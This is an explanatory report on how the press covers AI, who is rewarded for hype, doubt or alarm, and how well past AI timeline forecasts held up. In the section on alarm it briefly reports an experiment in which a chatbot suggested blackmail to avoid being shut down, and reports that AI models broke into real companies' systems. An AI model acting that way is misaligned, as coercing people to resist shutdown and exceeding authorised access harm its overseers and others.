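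Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026), in *Covering AI in Danish business*, studied 498 articles from 2025 about AI in Danish companies. The three, all trained as journalists, rated each article's headline and subheading by hand as positive (47%), neutral (32%) or negative (21%). In a trial on ten articles with a five-point scale, all three gave the same rating in only a quarter of cases, and they agreed better after cutting the scale to three points.

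In the trade press, 54% of articles were positive and 11% negative, while in the national media 38% were positive and 34% negative. Of the articles about costs, efficiency and results, 72% were positive, but these made up only about an eighth of the total. A third of all articles were about strategy, meaning what companies planned to do with AI, and 60% of those were positive. The Danish Chamber of Commerce had found that 73% of its members who used AI reported greater efficiency, but only 27% reported better revenue or earnings. Vestergaard and colleagues suspected that the press covered ambitions more than results. They also had the impression that most sources were executives and enthusiasts with a motive to promote the technology, but they didn't count the sources.

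### Why the studies disagree

The studies that measured tone used different material, and much of the disagreement disappears when one compares like with like.

| Study | Articles | Part rated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | 208 from three US dailies, 2021–2022 | Full text | 46% stress benefits, 37% costs |
| Piper and Pearman | 2,832 from four North American dailies, 2022–2024 | Article text | 33% negative |
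| *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* | 20,581 headlines, 2024–2025 | Headline | 18% positive, 5% negative |
| Vestergaard and colleagues, all media | 498 on AI in Danish companies, 2025 | Headline and subheading | 47% positive, 21% negative |
| Vestergaard and colleagues, national media | The national part of the same set | Headline and subheading | 38% positive, 34% negative |

All three studies that covered general newspapers found similar shares of negative coverage: 37% in the American dailies before ChatGPT, 33% in North America in a period spanning its launch, and 34% in Denmark in 2025. The match is partly luck, since people rated two of the sets and software rated the third, and the categories differ. Still, American caution and Danish enthusiasm seem less far apart than in the headline figures. Much of the gap in those figures comes from the trade press. The same three US dailies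 supply about 85% of Piper and Pearman's North American articles, so the press they call "cautionary" is largely the press Vicsek and colleagues call "cautious".

Studies that read only headlines miss most opinions. A headline such as "Google releases new model" is neutral, but the article below it may judge the model or quote a doubter. Vicsek and colleagues observed that most work on the period after ChatGPT looks at headlines or partial texts, because there are so many articles. *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis on 300 articles from the same three US dailies, is an exception. One of its eight main themes was whether the AI boom was a bubble, so the newspapers were still reporting doubts about the industry.

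None of this shows that AI gets special treatment. *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication* (2025) reports that most science news is positive, and cites an analysis of 774 articles on personalised medicine, about 82% of which presented the advances positively. Newspapers seem to cover new technology favourably in general, and their coverage of AI is restrained by comparison.

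### Tone and speed

News articles that criticise companies for falling behind on AI are negative in tone but make an optimistic claim about the technology. Vestergaard and colleagues give the Danish headline "Missed robot gains are costly in the construction industry" as an example of a negative article. It counts as negative under their rules because it presents a problem, but the writer evidently thinks that robots work and that builders are foolish to wait. The same pattern appeared more broadly in articles about companies that used little or no AI. The researchers rated 78% of these articles negative and observed that such companies mostly came across as slow or threatened.

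Alarming coverage can also spread belief in fast AI progress. A columnist who warns that AI may soon escape human control makes a stronger claim about its capabilities than a trade magazine that praises a new invoicing tool. Some of the alarm that Ryazanov and colleagues measured may therefore have had this effect. That could include criti-hype, in which a critic accepts a company's inflated claims as true. Other negative coverage, such as a report about pupils cheating with a chatbot, takes no position on what AI will be able to do in 2030.

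Vicsek and colleagues came closest to measuring expectations. They found that 41% of articles compared the present with the future, and the great majority of those described a future that was better in at least some respects. Articles that cited only people with a stake in the product were almost four times as likely to describe a better future as articles that cited only people without one. This suggests that such sources push expectations up, but the coders recorded only the direction of the expected change, so a journalist who expected slightly better translation software in ten years would have counted the same as one who expected AGI in two.

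Two other studies examined how large or certain news stories made the change from AI seem. *A Model for Analyzing Media Discourse* (Graves-Sandriman, 2026) found that news stories described generative AI as revolutionary and important, the same two descriptions used in stories about big data. Journalists evidently use these words for more than one new technology, so the words give little information about this one. Researchers at Manchester and Groningen read coverage from June 2020 to September 2023 in the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found less hype than critics had assumed, but also a recurring idea of "open-ended technological inevitability", which implies no particular date.

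Neither Vicsek and colleagues, nor Piper and Pearman, nor Vestergaard and colleagues recorded the dates that articles gave for future capabilities, or whether articles described progress as fast or slow, so their results can't show whether the press favours short timelines. To find out, a coder would have to record every date and every statement about pace, and compare them with forecasts from outside the news, such as surveys of researchers. If half of the surveyed experts expected a capability by 2040 and nine tenths of the articles quoted somebody who expected it by 2030, the press would be favouring the optimists, whatever its tone.

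Journalists sometimes misreport dates even when a forecaster publishes them. The AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, later updated its forecasts on a website whose default setting used the estimates of one member, Eli Lifland. The project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror all implied that this default was the view of his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo. The project said it had labelled the setting clearly, but it later changed the default. It also admitted that it had not displayed some of its older figures very prominently, which made another Washington Post error more understandable.

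Several prominent journalists had told readers to expect AGI when the critic Max Read gave an interview to the Columbia Journalism Review. He wanted journalists to be precise about what they were predicting, because a prediction of AGI can't turn out wrong if the term is undefined. He did not fault anyone for making the prediction.

### Promotional words in research papers

Journalists get many of their stories from scientists, who also compete for attention. One way to measure how hard scientists sell their work is to count promotional words. *Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (Cunningham, Smyth and Smyth, 2025) summarises an earlier study of about 2.4 million abstracts of research funded by the US National Institutes of Health. The researchers found that the use of 139 adjectives, such as "novel", "innovative", "robust" and "promising", grew significantly between 1985 and 2020.

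Cunningham and colleagues counted the same 139 promotional words in the abstracts of about 17 million journal articles from 2000 to 2024, covering every academic field, and divided each count by the abstract's length. The rate rose in all 23 fields, and rose faster from 2023. Business used the most promotional language for most of the period, but computer science, the field that produces most AI research, has now overtaken it.

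AI itself may be behind part of the recent jump, since researchers who use chatbots to polish their abstracts may end up sounding more excited than they are. Cunningham and colleagues listed 300 words that language models use far more often than people do, such as "delve". The quarter of abstracts with the most of these words contained about 30% more promotional words than the quarter with the fewest. However, "groundbreaking" was one of the ten strongest signs of machine writing, so the list may overlap with the list of promotional words. If it does, part of the association comes from counting the same words twice.

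The counts show a change in style, but they don't show that scientists exaggerate. "Significant" has a technical meaning in statistics, an algorithm may be novel and efficient, and nobody compared the adjectives with the results. The rise also occurred in philosophy and history, which suggests that its causes lie mainly in academic publishing, where a growing number of papers compete for reviewers' attention, so it is weak evidence of what AI researchers believe. Finding overclaiming in machine learning would take much longer than counting words, because someone would have to check claims such as "our model reads better than humans" against the tests the models actually passed.

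Petroc Sumner and his colleagues showed that news coverage is more likely to exaggerate when the academic press release behind it does, according to *A High-Scale Assessment of Social Media and Mainstream Media in Scientific Communication*. This is the best evidence that some of the slant begins before a journalist gets involved. Their study covered universities, and an AI company announcing a new model has more money at stake than a university announcing a paper. The Danish researchers left out press releases distributed by the news agency Ritzau, so their 47% doesn't include company announcements published that way, though it may include articles that reporters wrote from them.

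### Books and newsletters

All of these researchers sampled news media or journal abstracts. None sampled books, newsletters or podcasts, so their findings are no evidence either way about whether those favour optimism. Most of the samples would also exclude an essay that spreads on social media, as one by the AI entrepreneur Matt Shumer did.

The omission matters because newsletter writers work under different conditions from newspaper reporters. A reporter has an editor, a general audience and often a rule about contacting the other side, while a newsletter writer chooses the subject and answers to readers who already like the newsletter. Newsletter writers include both Mowshowitz, who expects fast progress, and Read, who distrusts talk of AGI.

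Books would be easier to study, because libraries keep them and their publication dates are known. A researcher could record the dates predicted in every general book on AI from 2015, 2020 and 2025 and compare them with sales. This would show what readers buy, but finding out what publishers prefer would require the proposals they turned down.

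## Who is rewarded for doubt or alarm?

Some publications sell doubt about AI, and others sell both doubt and alarm. In September 2026 the news outlet Zeteo published a pair of essays on whether AI might wipe out humanity. Nate Soares, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argued that the threat was real. The next day Paris Marx, a Canadian technology critic and podcast host, answered in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World* (2026) that such predictions generate press coverage and impress investors, and that the damage AI companies do to the environment is the greater threat. Marx's essay was for paying subscribers, and the editor's introduction urged other readers to become one, so Zeteo stood to gain whichever writer its readers agreed with.

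Sceptics can also sell books and give talks. Both sides' earnings are private, so public records can't show which side audiences pay more. Doubt could plausibly pay, though. When most speakers at a conference promise a revolution, the organiser has a reason to invite one who doesn't. A writer whom several thousand people pay to explain that AI is overrated risks losing income by changing sides. One participant in the exchange over Taylor's essay admitted to past pessimism in a comment thread, which is easier than doing so in a newsletter that people buy for its pessimism.

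### Respectability

Doubt can also protect a scientist's standing among colleagues. *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* (2026), published by The Philadelphia Inquirer with Washington Post reporting, states that most AI experts in universities and industry see no scientific support for claims that AI is an imminent danger to humanity. By that account, a researcher who doubts those claims agrees with most other experts.

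Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduced his post. Anil Dash had claimed almost the reverse, that technology workers hid their doubts behind enthusiasm. Both could be right, since Dash was writing about AI products and Coxon about extinction, but both relied on conversations that nobody else can check.

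### The AI winters

Older researchers have another reason for caution, because they remember the funding collapses called AI winters. Researchers have described one in the 1970s and another in the 1980s. *NLP Meets the World* (Wilson, 2025), a guide for language-technology researchers who talk to journalists, retells the history of the second from an account by the computer scientist James Hendler.

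One cause was that the American government cut its funding for AI research in the 1970s. Hendler explained the thinking behind the cuts by quoting a 1973 British report, in which James Lighthill found that no part of the field had "produced the major impact that was then promised". Projects with approved grants continued until their grants ended, so the damage appeared only five to ten years later. Meanwhile, AI researchers had "disowned" expert systems, which industry was using successfully, and moved on to topics where they had made less progress. Computers able to run AI programs also became much cheaper and easier to own, which disrupted the balance of power within research.

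Only the funding cuts had much to do with broken promises. When the field disowned expert systems, it claimed too little and lost credit for something that worked. The history therefore supports accurate reporting, including of successes, more than general caution. Wilson similarly advised researchers to remind the public of older successes such as spam filters and searchable scans of old books.

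He also thought that realistic expectations would do the field little harm compared with a collapse, but admitted that one researcher's restraint is unlikely to change what the public thinks. A scientist who exaggerates keeps the whole benefit, such as a grant or an interview, but shares the harm of any later winter with thousands of colleagues. Disapproval from those colleagues probably restrains scientists more than fear of a winter does. That disapproval can also make forecasts too cautious, because few people will blame a scientist when a technology arrives earlier than predicted.

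The same fear of a collapse can have the opposite effect on executives who own shares, giving them reason to sound confident for as long as possible. The money at risk in the 1970s came from governments, but much of it now comes from investors, who may sell if an executive admits that progress has slowed.

### Andrew Ng's incentives for doomsaying

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who co-founded Google Brain, set out the rewards for alarm in a Halloween letter to his newsletter's readers, The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*. He listed five:

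- Companies that train large models can press governments to burden their competitors, including those that release their models openly.
- Entrepreneurs can excite investors, since a technology able to destroy the world must be worth a lot.
- Anyone can get attention cheaply by frightening people.
- A company or a legislator can pose as the saviour.
- Somebody who persuades lawmakers to impose new duties on AI developers can sell them help with compliance. Ng accused a prominent backer of SB-1047, a proposed Californian AI safety law, of a conflict of interest of this kind.

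Attention is the only one of these rewards available to a professor with no company or shares, so the rewards explain alarm among founders better than among academics.

Alarm has been rewarded with attention in at least one case. Drew Spartz, who makes YouTube videos about AI safety, told fellow creators about his video on an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it could use blackmail to avoid a shutdown. The video flopped at first. He then replaced "blackmail" in the title with "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper, and it reached 10 million views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. YouTube might have begun to recommend the video anyway, but its content was unchanged and its audience grew just after he changed the title.

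Alarm can bring in donations too. By 31 July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had admitted that their models had broken into real companies' systems. In a livestream that day, which ran for more than two hours, the host of the programme Doom Debates spent about 16 minutes on fundraising, going by the timestamps in Shapira (2026), *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH*.

Ng also described how alarm can grow without anyone planning it. He had seen people make mild statements, receive praise for them and become more alarmist over time. After a few steps, they felt obliged to stay consistent with their earlier statements. This is a form of motivated reasoning, and it would affect a sceptic just as easily if followers praised each report of a chatbot's failure.

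He wrote that individual motives are hard to guess and that he preferred to argue about what a policy would do. He also had a side in the argument, because he said he strongly favoured open-source software and he expected the regulation to burden its developers.

### Warnings as advertising

Critics who detest a company can still advertise its products by repeating its claims, a practice called criti-hype. For example, a columnist might read that a new model can replace lawyers, believe it, and write an outraged column about what will happen to the lawyers.

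In *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, the freelance writer Ioan Marc Jones (2026) applied the word "criti-hype" to the companies themselves, defining it as "hyperbolic self-criticism to promote the power of tech". His examples included Coxon and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic and had estimated a 10% chance that AI kills all humans within about ten years. Jones complained that they offered no evidence and that journalists hardly asked for any. Six weeks before Anthropic's IPO, he wrote that he could no longer tell whether a new catastrophe was real or whether "an IPO lurks around the corner".

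Jones had a point about the 10%, which is hard to assess without the reasoning behind it. But a badly supported number isn't necessarily a sales pitch, and Coxon had just left the company. Jones also warned in the same piece that rogue AI might build bioweapons or attack critical infrastructure, which only a very capable system could do. He was writing for Pull the Plug, a British campaign that asks visitors to donate and march, so it can also benefit from a frightening threat.

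In late 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely examined the claim that talk of extinction is marketing for AI by collecting what technology executives had said about extinction. He reasoned that if such talk sold AI, the people selling the most should have talked about it the most. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had all warned of extinction, and so had Elon Musk. But Satya Nadella of Microsoft was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast", and Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the danger overhyped. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia had grown in market value from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in two years, said AI was no different from how microwaves work.

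The timing also doesn't fit the idea that AI executives raise alarm to promote their companies. In February 2015, nearly a year before he and others founded OpenAI, Sam Altman called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. By November 2023, when he was running a valuable company, he said he didn't think we would all go extinct. His September 2024 essay on the coming age of AI didn't mention extinction. A month later, Dario Amodei, whom Lovely considered the most worried of the chief executives after Musk, published a long essay on how good the future could be.

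Warnings also had a downside, because they invite regulation. Google, OpenAI and Meta opposed SB-1047, which California's governor vetoed. According to a book by the reporter Cade Metz, Mark Zuckerberg invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to get him to tone down his warnings, because Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

Lovely's evidence counts strongly against the idea that the technology giants invented the story, but it is weaker on start-ups, whose interests differ. Unlike Microsoft, which already had software to sell, OpenAI in 2015 had only an account of the future to win over donors and researchers. One reader replied that Altman's record would also fit a founder who invoked the fear of extinction to gain support for a safety organisation, then stopped invoking it once reassurance became more useful. Lovely agreed that OpenAI had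 gained the most from hype, though he guessed that Altman had meant what he wrote in 2015.

The trend Lovely described has since reversed. Amodei and Altman called for a slower pace in September 2026, and Amodei did so again on the day his company went public. The timing fits the marketing explanation better than the events of 2024 did, but investors seem to have taken the remarks as bad news.

Mowshowitz made a different argument against the marketing explanation in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. He wrote that AI companies discourage their staff from discussing extinction, mostly through workplace culture and sometimes by withholding permission, and that Anthropic is especially strict. He argued that a company that wanted to spread the story would let its staff tell it, and that worried employees would not keep resigning to speak. He cited no written policy, and a company might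 like its chief executive's polished warnings but fear an engineer's blunt ones. It is much harder to see what a company gains from a resignation like Coxon's, in which he told millions of readers that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was behaving responsibly.

### Paid creators

By 2026, organisations on both sides were paying people with large online followings, and these payments are easier to trace than motives.

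ControlAI, a British non-profit, says on its web page *Superintelligent AI* that leading experts rank AI with nuclear war as an extinction risk, and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence. The videos on its own YouTube channel drew just over 8,000 views in total in 2025 and 2026. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer, one paid collaboration with a YouTube creator drew 1.6 million, and an episode of the popular science series SciShow that ControlAI sponsored drew 1.8 million. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, explained that there was a "massive awareness gap" and that people now get their information from creators. Hank Green, SciShow's presenter, said he wanted to expose viewers to a variety of opinions, though he leaned towards thinking it silly that AI would kill us.

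Other groups pay for ongoing work on AI's risks. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, has funded 30 projects and said it planned to spend $100,000 a month. Its *Digital Media Accelerator* invites applications from people who already have a following, especially those willing to cover AI safety regularly. Open Philanthropy's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* lists books, newsletters, documentaries and podcasts among the things the foundation would support. The foundation asks for thoughtful work based on evidence. A fellowship in Berkeley required its dozen or so creators to devote 60% of their output for eight weeks to AI's effects on society, which could include automation at work as well as catastrophe.

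The AI industry also funds political advocacy. Leading the Future is a super PAC, a fund that can raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. Fortune (2025) reported that its network had $100 million and that its backers included OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Its offshoot Build American AI runs ads calling for AI to be regulated federally instead of by the states, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025).

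WIRED reported in 2026 that Build American AI was also paying influencers. The Insider's *Американская НКО оплатила кампанию в соцсетях в поддержку ИИ* summarised the findings. Lifestyle creators first praised American innovation. One with 1.4 million Instagram followers marked her post as an advertisement, but the post did not name the advertiser until later. Marketing agencies then offered creators $5,000 per TikTok video to present China's technological progress as a threat. In a sample script, the speaker worried that China would get her children's data and take American jobs. WIRED learned this from an employee of one agency and several creators who had received offers. Some creators refused because they disliked the emphasis on China, according to IBTimes UK's *Influencers Reportedly Being Paid to Frame Chinese AI as a Threat*.

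OpenAI replied that it had no corporate ties to either group and had not given them money or other support. The software company Palantir, whose executives Leading the Future had listed as supporters, also denied funding them. OpenAI's denial doesn't cover Brockman, who donated to the super PAC with his wife. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* traced $500,000 from the super PAC to Build American AI by the end of 2025. Build American AI doesn't have to name its other donors, so Brockman's share of any $5,000 offer is unknown.

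A larger campaign may have run on X. In November 2026, Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* identified over 80 influencers who had "likely" received money to promote articles friendly to the industry, including attacks on "AI doomers". Most did not disclose any payment. *Paid influencers pushed Nvidia’s China chip sales while attacking AI critics* (Radauskas, 2026) added that some posts targeted Anthropic. Model Republic belongs to The Midas Project, a group that campaigns against the AI industry and pays for messages of its own. In *Guess Who Doesn’t Think Human Extinction is Sci Fi?*, Woodhouse disclosed to his subscribers that the group employed him to make YouTube videos about AI risk.

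### Whether the incentives cancel out

The known payments for reaching the public look far from equal across optimism, doubt and alarm, so readers have less reason to hope that the rewards for each balance out.

| Payer | What the money was for | Sum | Known reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Elections and advertisements | $100 million for the network | Unknown |
| Build American AI | Advertisements to sign up supporters | $500,000 to $600,000 | 10 to 12 million views |
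| Build American AI, through agencies | TikTok videos about China | $5,000 offered per video | Unknown |
| ControlAI | Two sponsored YouTube videos | Unknown | 3.4 million views |
| Future of Life Institute | Creators who cover AI risk | $100,000 a month planned | Unknown |

The industry's network has about 80 times as much money as the Future of Life Institute planned to spend in a year, but much of that money is for elections. Anthropic has funded Public First Action, which opposes the network on regulation. Donors worried about AI have spent hundreds of millions of dollars on research groups and grants over the past decade, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

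A view of an advertisement is not equivalent to a view of a video. Build American AI paid about five cents a view for its advertisements, or about 20 views per dollar. Mox's *A fellowship for AI safety video creators* estimated that a dollar spent on AI safety videos buys about 120 minutes of viewing. To match that, each view of Build American AI's advertisements would have to last about six minutes, and hardly any advertisement holds viewers that long. However, Mox gave its figure while recruiting for its own programme, and Build American AI wanted people's contact details more than their time.

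Coxon's unpaid post had 24.1 million views within two days, more than all the known paid views in the table combined. The pollster David Shor, whom Mowshowitz quoted, found that AI's importance to voters had risen as much in one week that September as in the whole year before. Other AI news was breaking at the time, so it is unclear how much of the rise the post caused.

The $5,000 offer is the most direct of these rewards, since the creator is paid to read a script. Equity in an AI company is worth far more but is a much less direct reward. An Anthropic engineer isn't paid per forecast, though her shares may gain value when investors expect fast progress. A paid video isn't evidence of what its presenter believes, so it mainly affects viewers who don't know about the fee. Equity and professional standing are more likely to affect what experts themselves believe. Nobody has measured how much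 either kind of reward changes when the public expects AGI.

The rewards also concern two separate claims, one about how dangerous AI is and one about how fast it is advancing. The industry's super PAC and ControlAI are opponents on danger but often allies on speed, because a machine would have to be very capable either to wipe out humanity or to win a race against China. New Lines Magazine's *AI Hype and Panic Are Two Sides of the Same Coin* made a similar comparison. The alliance isn't complete, since an attack on "doomers" can also encourage people to think that AI is nothing special, as Huang's remark about microwaves did. But none of the payments in the table was for saying that progress is slow, and although that view attracts subscribers and is respectable, it has no known sponsor on that scale.

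Sometimes the same people have a stake in both alarm and growth. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype employee, are among the most influential donors to AI safety, and both were early investors in Anthropic. If they kept their shares, they gain when the public believes that AI is powerful, whether people are hopeful or afraid. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and has criticised its safety practices, told the Washington Post that safety advocates do not raise the alarm to help AI companies. But he saw a real risk that many advocates were too close to the companies to propose anything that would hurt those companies much.

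## Have people with a stake made worse predictions?

If money or status biases forecasts about AI, people who gain from fast progress should make less accurate forecasts than people who don't. Testing this requires asking both groups the same question, with the same definition and deadline, and scoring their answers after the deadline. Comparing the answers earlier shows only whether the groups disagree. Nobody seems to have run this test with the forecasters' shareholdings on record, so the evidence comes from comparisons between professions and from the records of a few well-known people.

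### Why a forecaster might shade an honest opinion

*The strategy of professional forecasting* (Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen, 2006) develops an economic theory of how people forecast when they care about their careers as well as about being right. *Forecasters’ Objectives and Strategies* (Marinovic, Ottaviani and Sørensen, 2012) combines the theory's two parts in one model.

Every forecaster in the model knows the consensus and also has some private evidence. An honest forecast is the average of the two, weighted by how precise each one is. If the consensus date for AGI is 2050, a forecaster's private evidence points to 2030, and the two are equally precise, her honest forecast is 2040.

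Now suppose she wants a reputation for good research. If she publishes her real forecast of 2040, readers who believe she is honest can infer that her research pointed to 2030. Since she expects AGI in about 2040, she expects that research to look ten years off. She would rather readers thought it had pointed to 2040, and to give that impression she has to publish 2045, so concern for her reputation pulls her forecast towards the consensus. If readers realise this, they will stop taking her number literally, and she can then credibly tell them only that she expects AGI sooner than most people do.

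A contest gives her the opposite incentive. If all the fame is split among the people who name the right year, being right about a popular year earns her only a small share. She does better to choose a less popular year, even though this makes her slightly less likely to be right. In the model, with these numbers, she publishes a date of about 2038.

Neither motive inherently favours early dates. In a contest, an analyst whose research pointed to 2090 would publish too late a date. The effect of reputation depends on whose consensus the forecaster hears. It would have pushed published dates later in 2019, when most leading researchers thought AGI was far away, but earlier at the San Francisco parties Karpathy described.

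Equity is different because it rewards forecasts that lean in one direction. Marinovic and colleagues cover this case in an extension of their model, where the audience rewards optimism itself and forecasts become biased on average. They cite evidence from stock analysts, whose employers often want business from the companies the analysts rate. Analysts with a history of optimism had more successful careers, even after researchers controlled for accuracy. Competition between analysts seems to reduce the bias.

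To see which motive was stronger among economists, Marinovic and colleagues fitted the model to 1,318 forecasts of American economic growth that Business Week published between 1972 and 2004. Honest forecasters would have put a weight of about 13% on their private information. The economists put about 27% on it, which suggests that they were competing to stand out, although overconfidence would produce the same pattern. Forecasts were even more spread out in an anonymous survey, where nobody can win fame, and that is hard to explain by competition.

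In a laboratory test by Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, *Looking into Crystal Balls*, people who cared about their reputation reported more truthfully when the outcome was more uncertain. The theory predicts this, though some of their behaviour didn't fit it. The result is mildly encouraging for AGI forecasts, because opinion about AGI is so unsettled that forecasters have little consensus to follow to protect their reputations.

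### Fame and accuracy

The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of whether prominent experts forecast well. For almost 20 years he asked experts to give probabilities for political and economic outcomes, usually with three options, such as whether a government would lose, keep or strengthen its position at the next election. Collins reports in *Tetlock’s Expert Political Judgment* that the experts barely beat a rule that gave each option a one-third chance. They did much better than Berkeley undergraduates, but worse than simple formulas that assumed the recent past would continue.

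Begley reports in *Why Pundits Get Things Wrong* that Tetlock's data covered 82,361 predictions by 284 people. Doctorates, policy experience and access to classified information made no difference to accuracy, but the pundits the media sought out most were the least accurate.

Tetlock explained this by the media's preference for "hedgehogs", who confidently apply one big theory to everything and make better television. "Foxes", who combine many ideas and hedge, were more accurate. In *The problem with punditry*, Tetlock reported that experts who predicted booms gave a 65% probability to rosy outcomes that happened 15% of the time, while experts who predicted doom gave 70% to bleak outcomes that happened 12% of the time. Both groups were far too confident, and the pessimists were slightly worse.

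This is good evidence that confident people get attention, but not that attention makes people overconfident, because producers may book guests who were already overconfident. It also applies only partly to AI. In politics, the safest forecast is usually that little will change, but AI systems have improved so quickly that a forecaster who expected next year's models to resemble this year's would have been badly wrong. Tetlock also told WNYC Studios' *The Guessing Game* that hedgehogs had made a disproportionate share of the most far-sighted predictions of the previous 50 years, although their predictions were worse on average. One brilliant forecast is therefore weak evidence that the forecaster will be right again.

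### Sixty years of dates for human-level AI

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) used a database of 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the forecaster had given a range.

They tested two popular jokes about such predictions. One is that people expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying. Of the 55 predictions for which they could estimate the author's life expectancy, only 12 fell within five years of the author's expected death. The other joke is that AI is always about 20 years away, and they found some support for it. Among those they labelled experts, 21 of 62 predictions put AI between 16 and 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 other predictions. Fifteen predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern.

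A twenty-year prediction is convenient for the person making it, because it is near enough to make work on AI seem important now and far enough away that they will probably have moved on before anyone can check. But people also tend to say twenty years when they have little idea, so the pattern doesn't prove that anyone was being strategic.

Armstrong and Sotala's best-known finding, that experts' predictions looked just like other people's, was a mistake. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains that they had misread a spreadsheet column. The column recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, and Ray Kurzweil and several others appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala acknowledged the error.

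Armstrong then grouped the predictions by profession. People working specifically on AGI placed 54% of their predictions 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% for other AI researchers, 47% for futurists and 13% for everyone else. The AGI researchers placed 8% of their predictions more than 75 years ahead, compared with 50% for people outside these fields. Armstrong called the data "incredibly sparse".

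The people with the most to gain from AGI arriving soon expected it soonest. AGI researchers needed funders who believed in AGI, and futurists needed readers. But a selection effect would produce the same pattern without biasing anyone's judgement, because hardly anyone would spend a career trying to build something they didn't expect until 2150.

### Who expects what in 2026

Current forecasts show an even wider gap between company leaders and everyone else. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who are people with excellent records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The website Metaculus combines the forecasts of anyone who signs up. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), by Katja Grace and colleagues, reports the AI Impacts survey of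 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences.

| Forecaster | Milestone | Date | Forecast made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | AI smarter than any one person | End of 2027 | August 2026 |
| Dario Amodei | AI on the level of Nobel laureates | 2026 or 2027 | Early 2025 |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI" | August 2028 | July 2026 |
| Metaculus | "First general AI system" | October 2032 | July 2026 |
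| Superforecasters | AGI, on a strict definition | 2047 | April–May 2026 |
| Experts | AGI, on the same definition | 2050 | April–May 2026 |
| AI Impacts survey | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2047 | October 2023 |
| AI Impacts survey | Every occupation can be fully automated | 2116 | October 2023 |

All the dates except Musk's and Amodei's are medians, and Karpathy's estimate of a decade would fall in the middle of the table. The two men with the largest stakes gave the earliest dates, but different definitions alone can account for a large part of the gap. The last two rows come from the same survey and describe milestones that sound almost identical, yet their median dates are 69 years apart. The respondents' finances don't explain that difference.

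The Forecasting Research Institute defines AGI strictly. An AGI must outperform professionals at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their tasks, for at most five times the cost of human labour. The forecast date is the year in which most of the panel will agree that this has happened. The medians also assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Including the other 20% would move the experts' median to roughly 2057. Metaculus's harder question has a different kind of requirement, a robot that can assemble a model car.

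Information may also explain some of the gap. Company leaders see new models months before the public does, and some noticed early that larger models kept getting better. There is also a selection effect, since people who think AGI is unrealistic don't found companies to build it.

The institute's two main groups are a better comparison, because they answered the same question at the same time. The experts gave a later date than the superforecasters, although more of them work on AI. On software, the median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2030, compared with 2028 for the median superforecaster and 2037 for the median member of the public. If working near AI made people expect faster progress, the experts should have given the earliest dates. But the expert panel includes economists and policy researchers as well as AI scientists, and in an earlier round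 the experts tended to predict more progress wherever the two groups disagreed.

The AI Futures Project is harder to place in the table because it forecasts an "Automated Coder", an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers if it could have only one of the two for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), the project reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier. The project sells no AI, but it became famous for a scenario of very fast progress.

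People with the same information and the same stake can still disagree widely. Erdil and Barnett worked together at Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, and soon afterwards helped found the start-up Mechanize. In a conversation recorded in early 2025, Erdil expected economic growth to take about 35 years to exceed 5% a year, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. They agreed about what AI could do at the time but disagreed about how soon it would acquire common sense and the ability to carry out long plans. Incentives don't explain that difference, which is about as large as the one they saw between Barnett and Amodei.

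### Simon, Hinton and Musk

Some optimistic forecasts are old enough to check. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted in 1957 that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would prove an important new mathematical theorem. A computer did not beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in a match until 1997. In 1965 Simon wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which they still cannot.

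Simon had no shares in an AI company. His stake was in the standing of a new field that he had helped to create and that depended on government money. His programs had already proved theorems in logic, and he seems to have assumed that the rest would be no harder. His forecast was clearly wrong, and it shows that a person can be far too optimistic without any financial reward.

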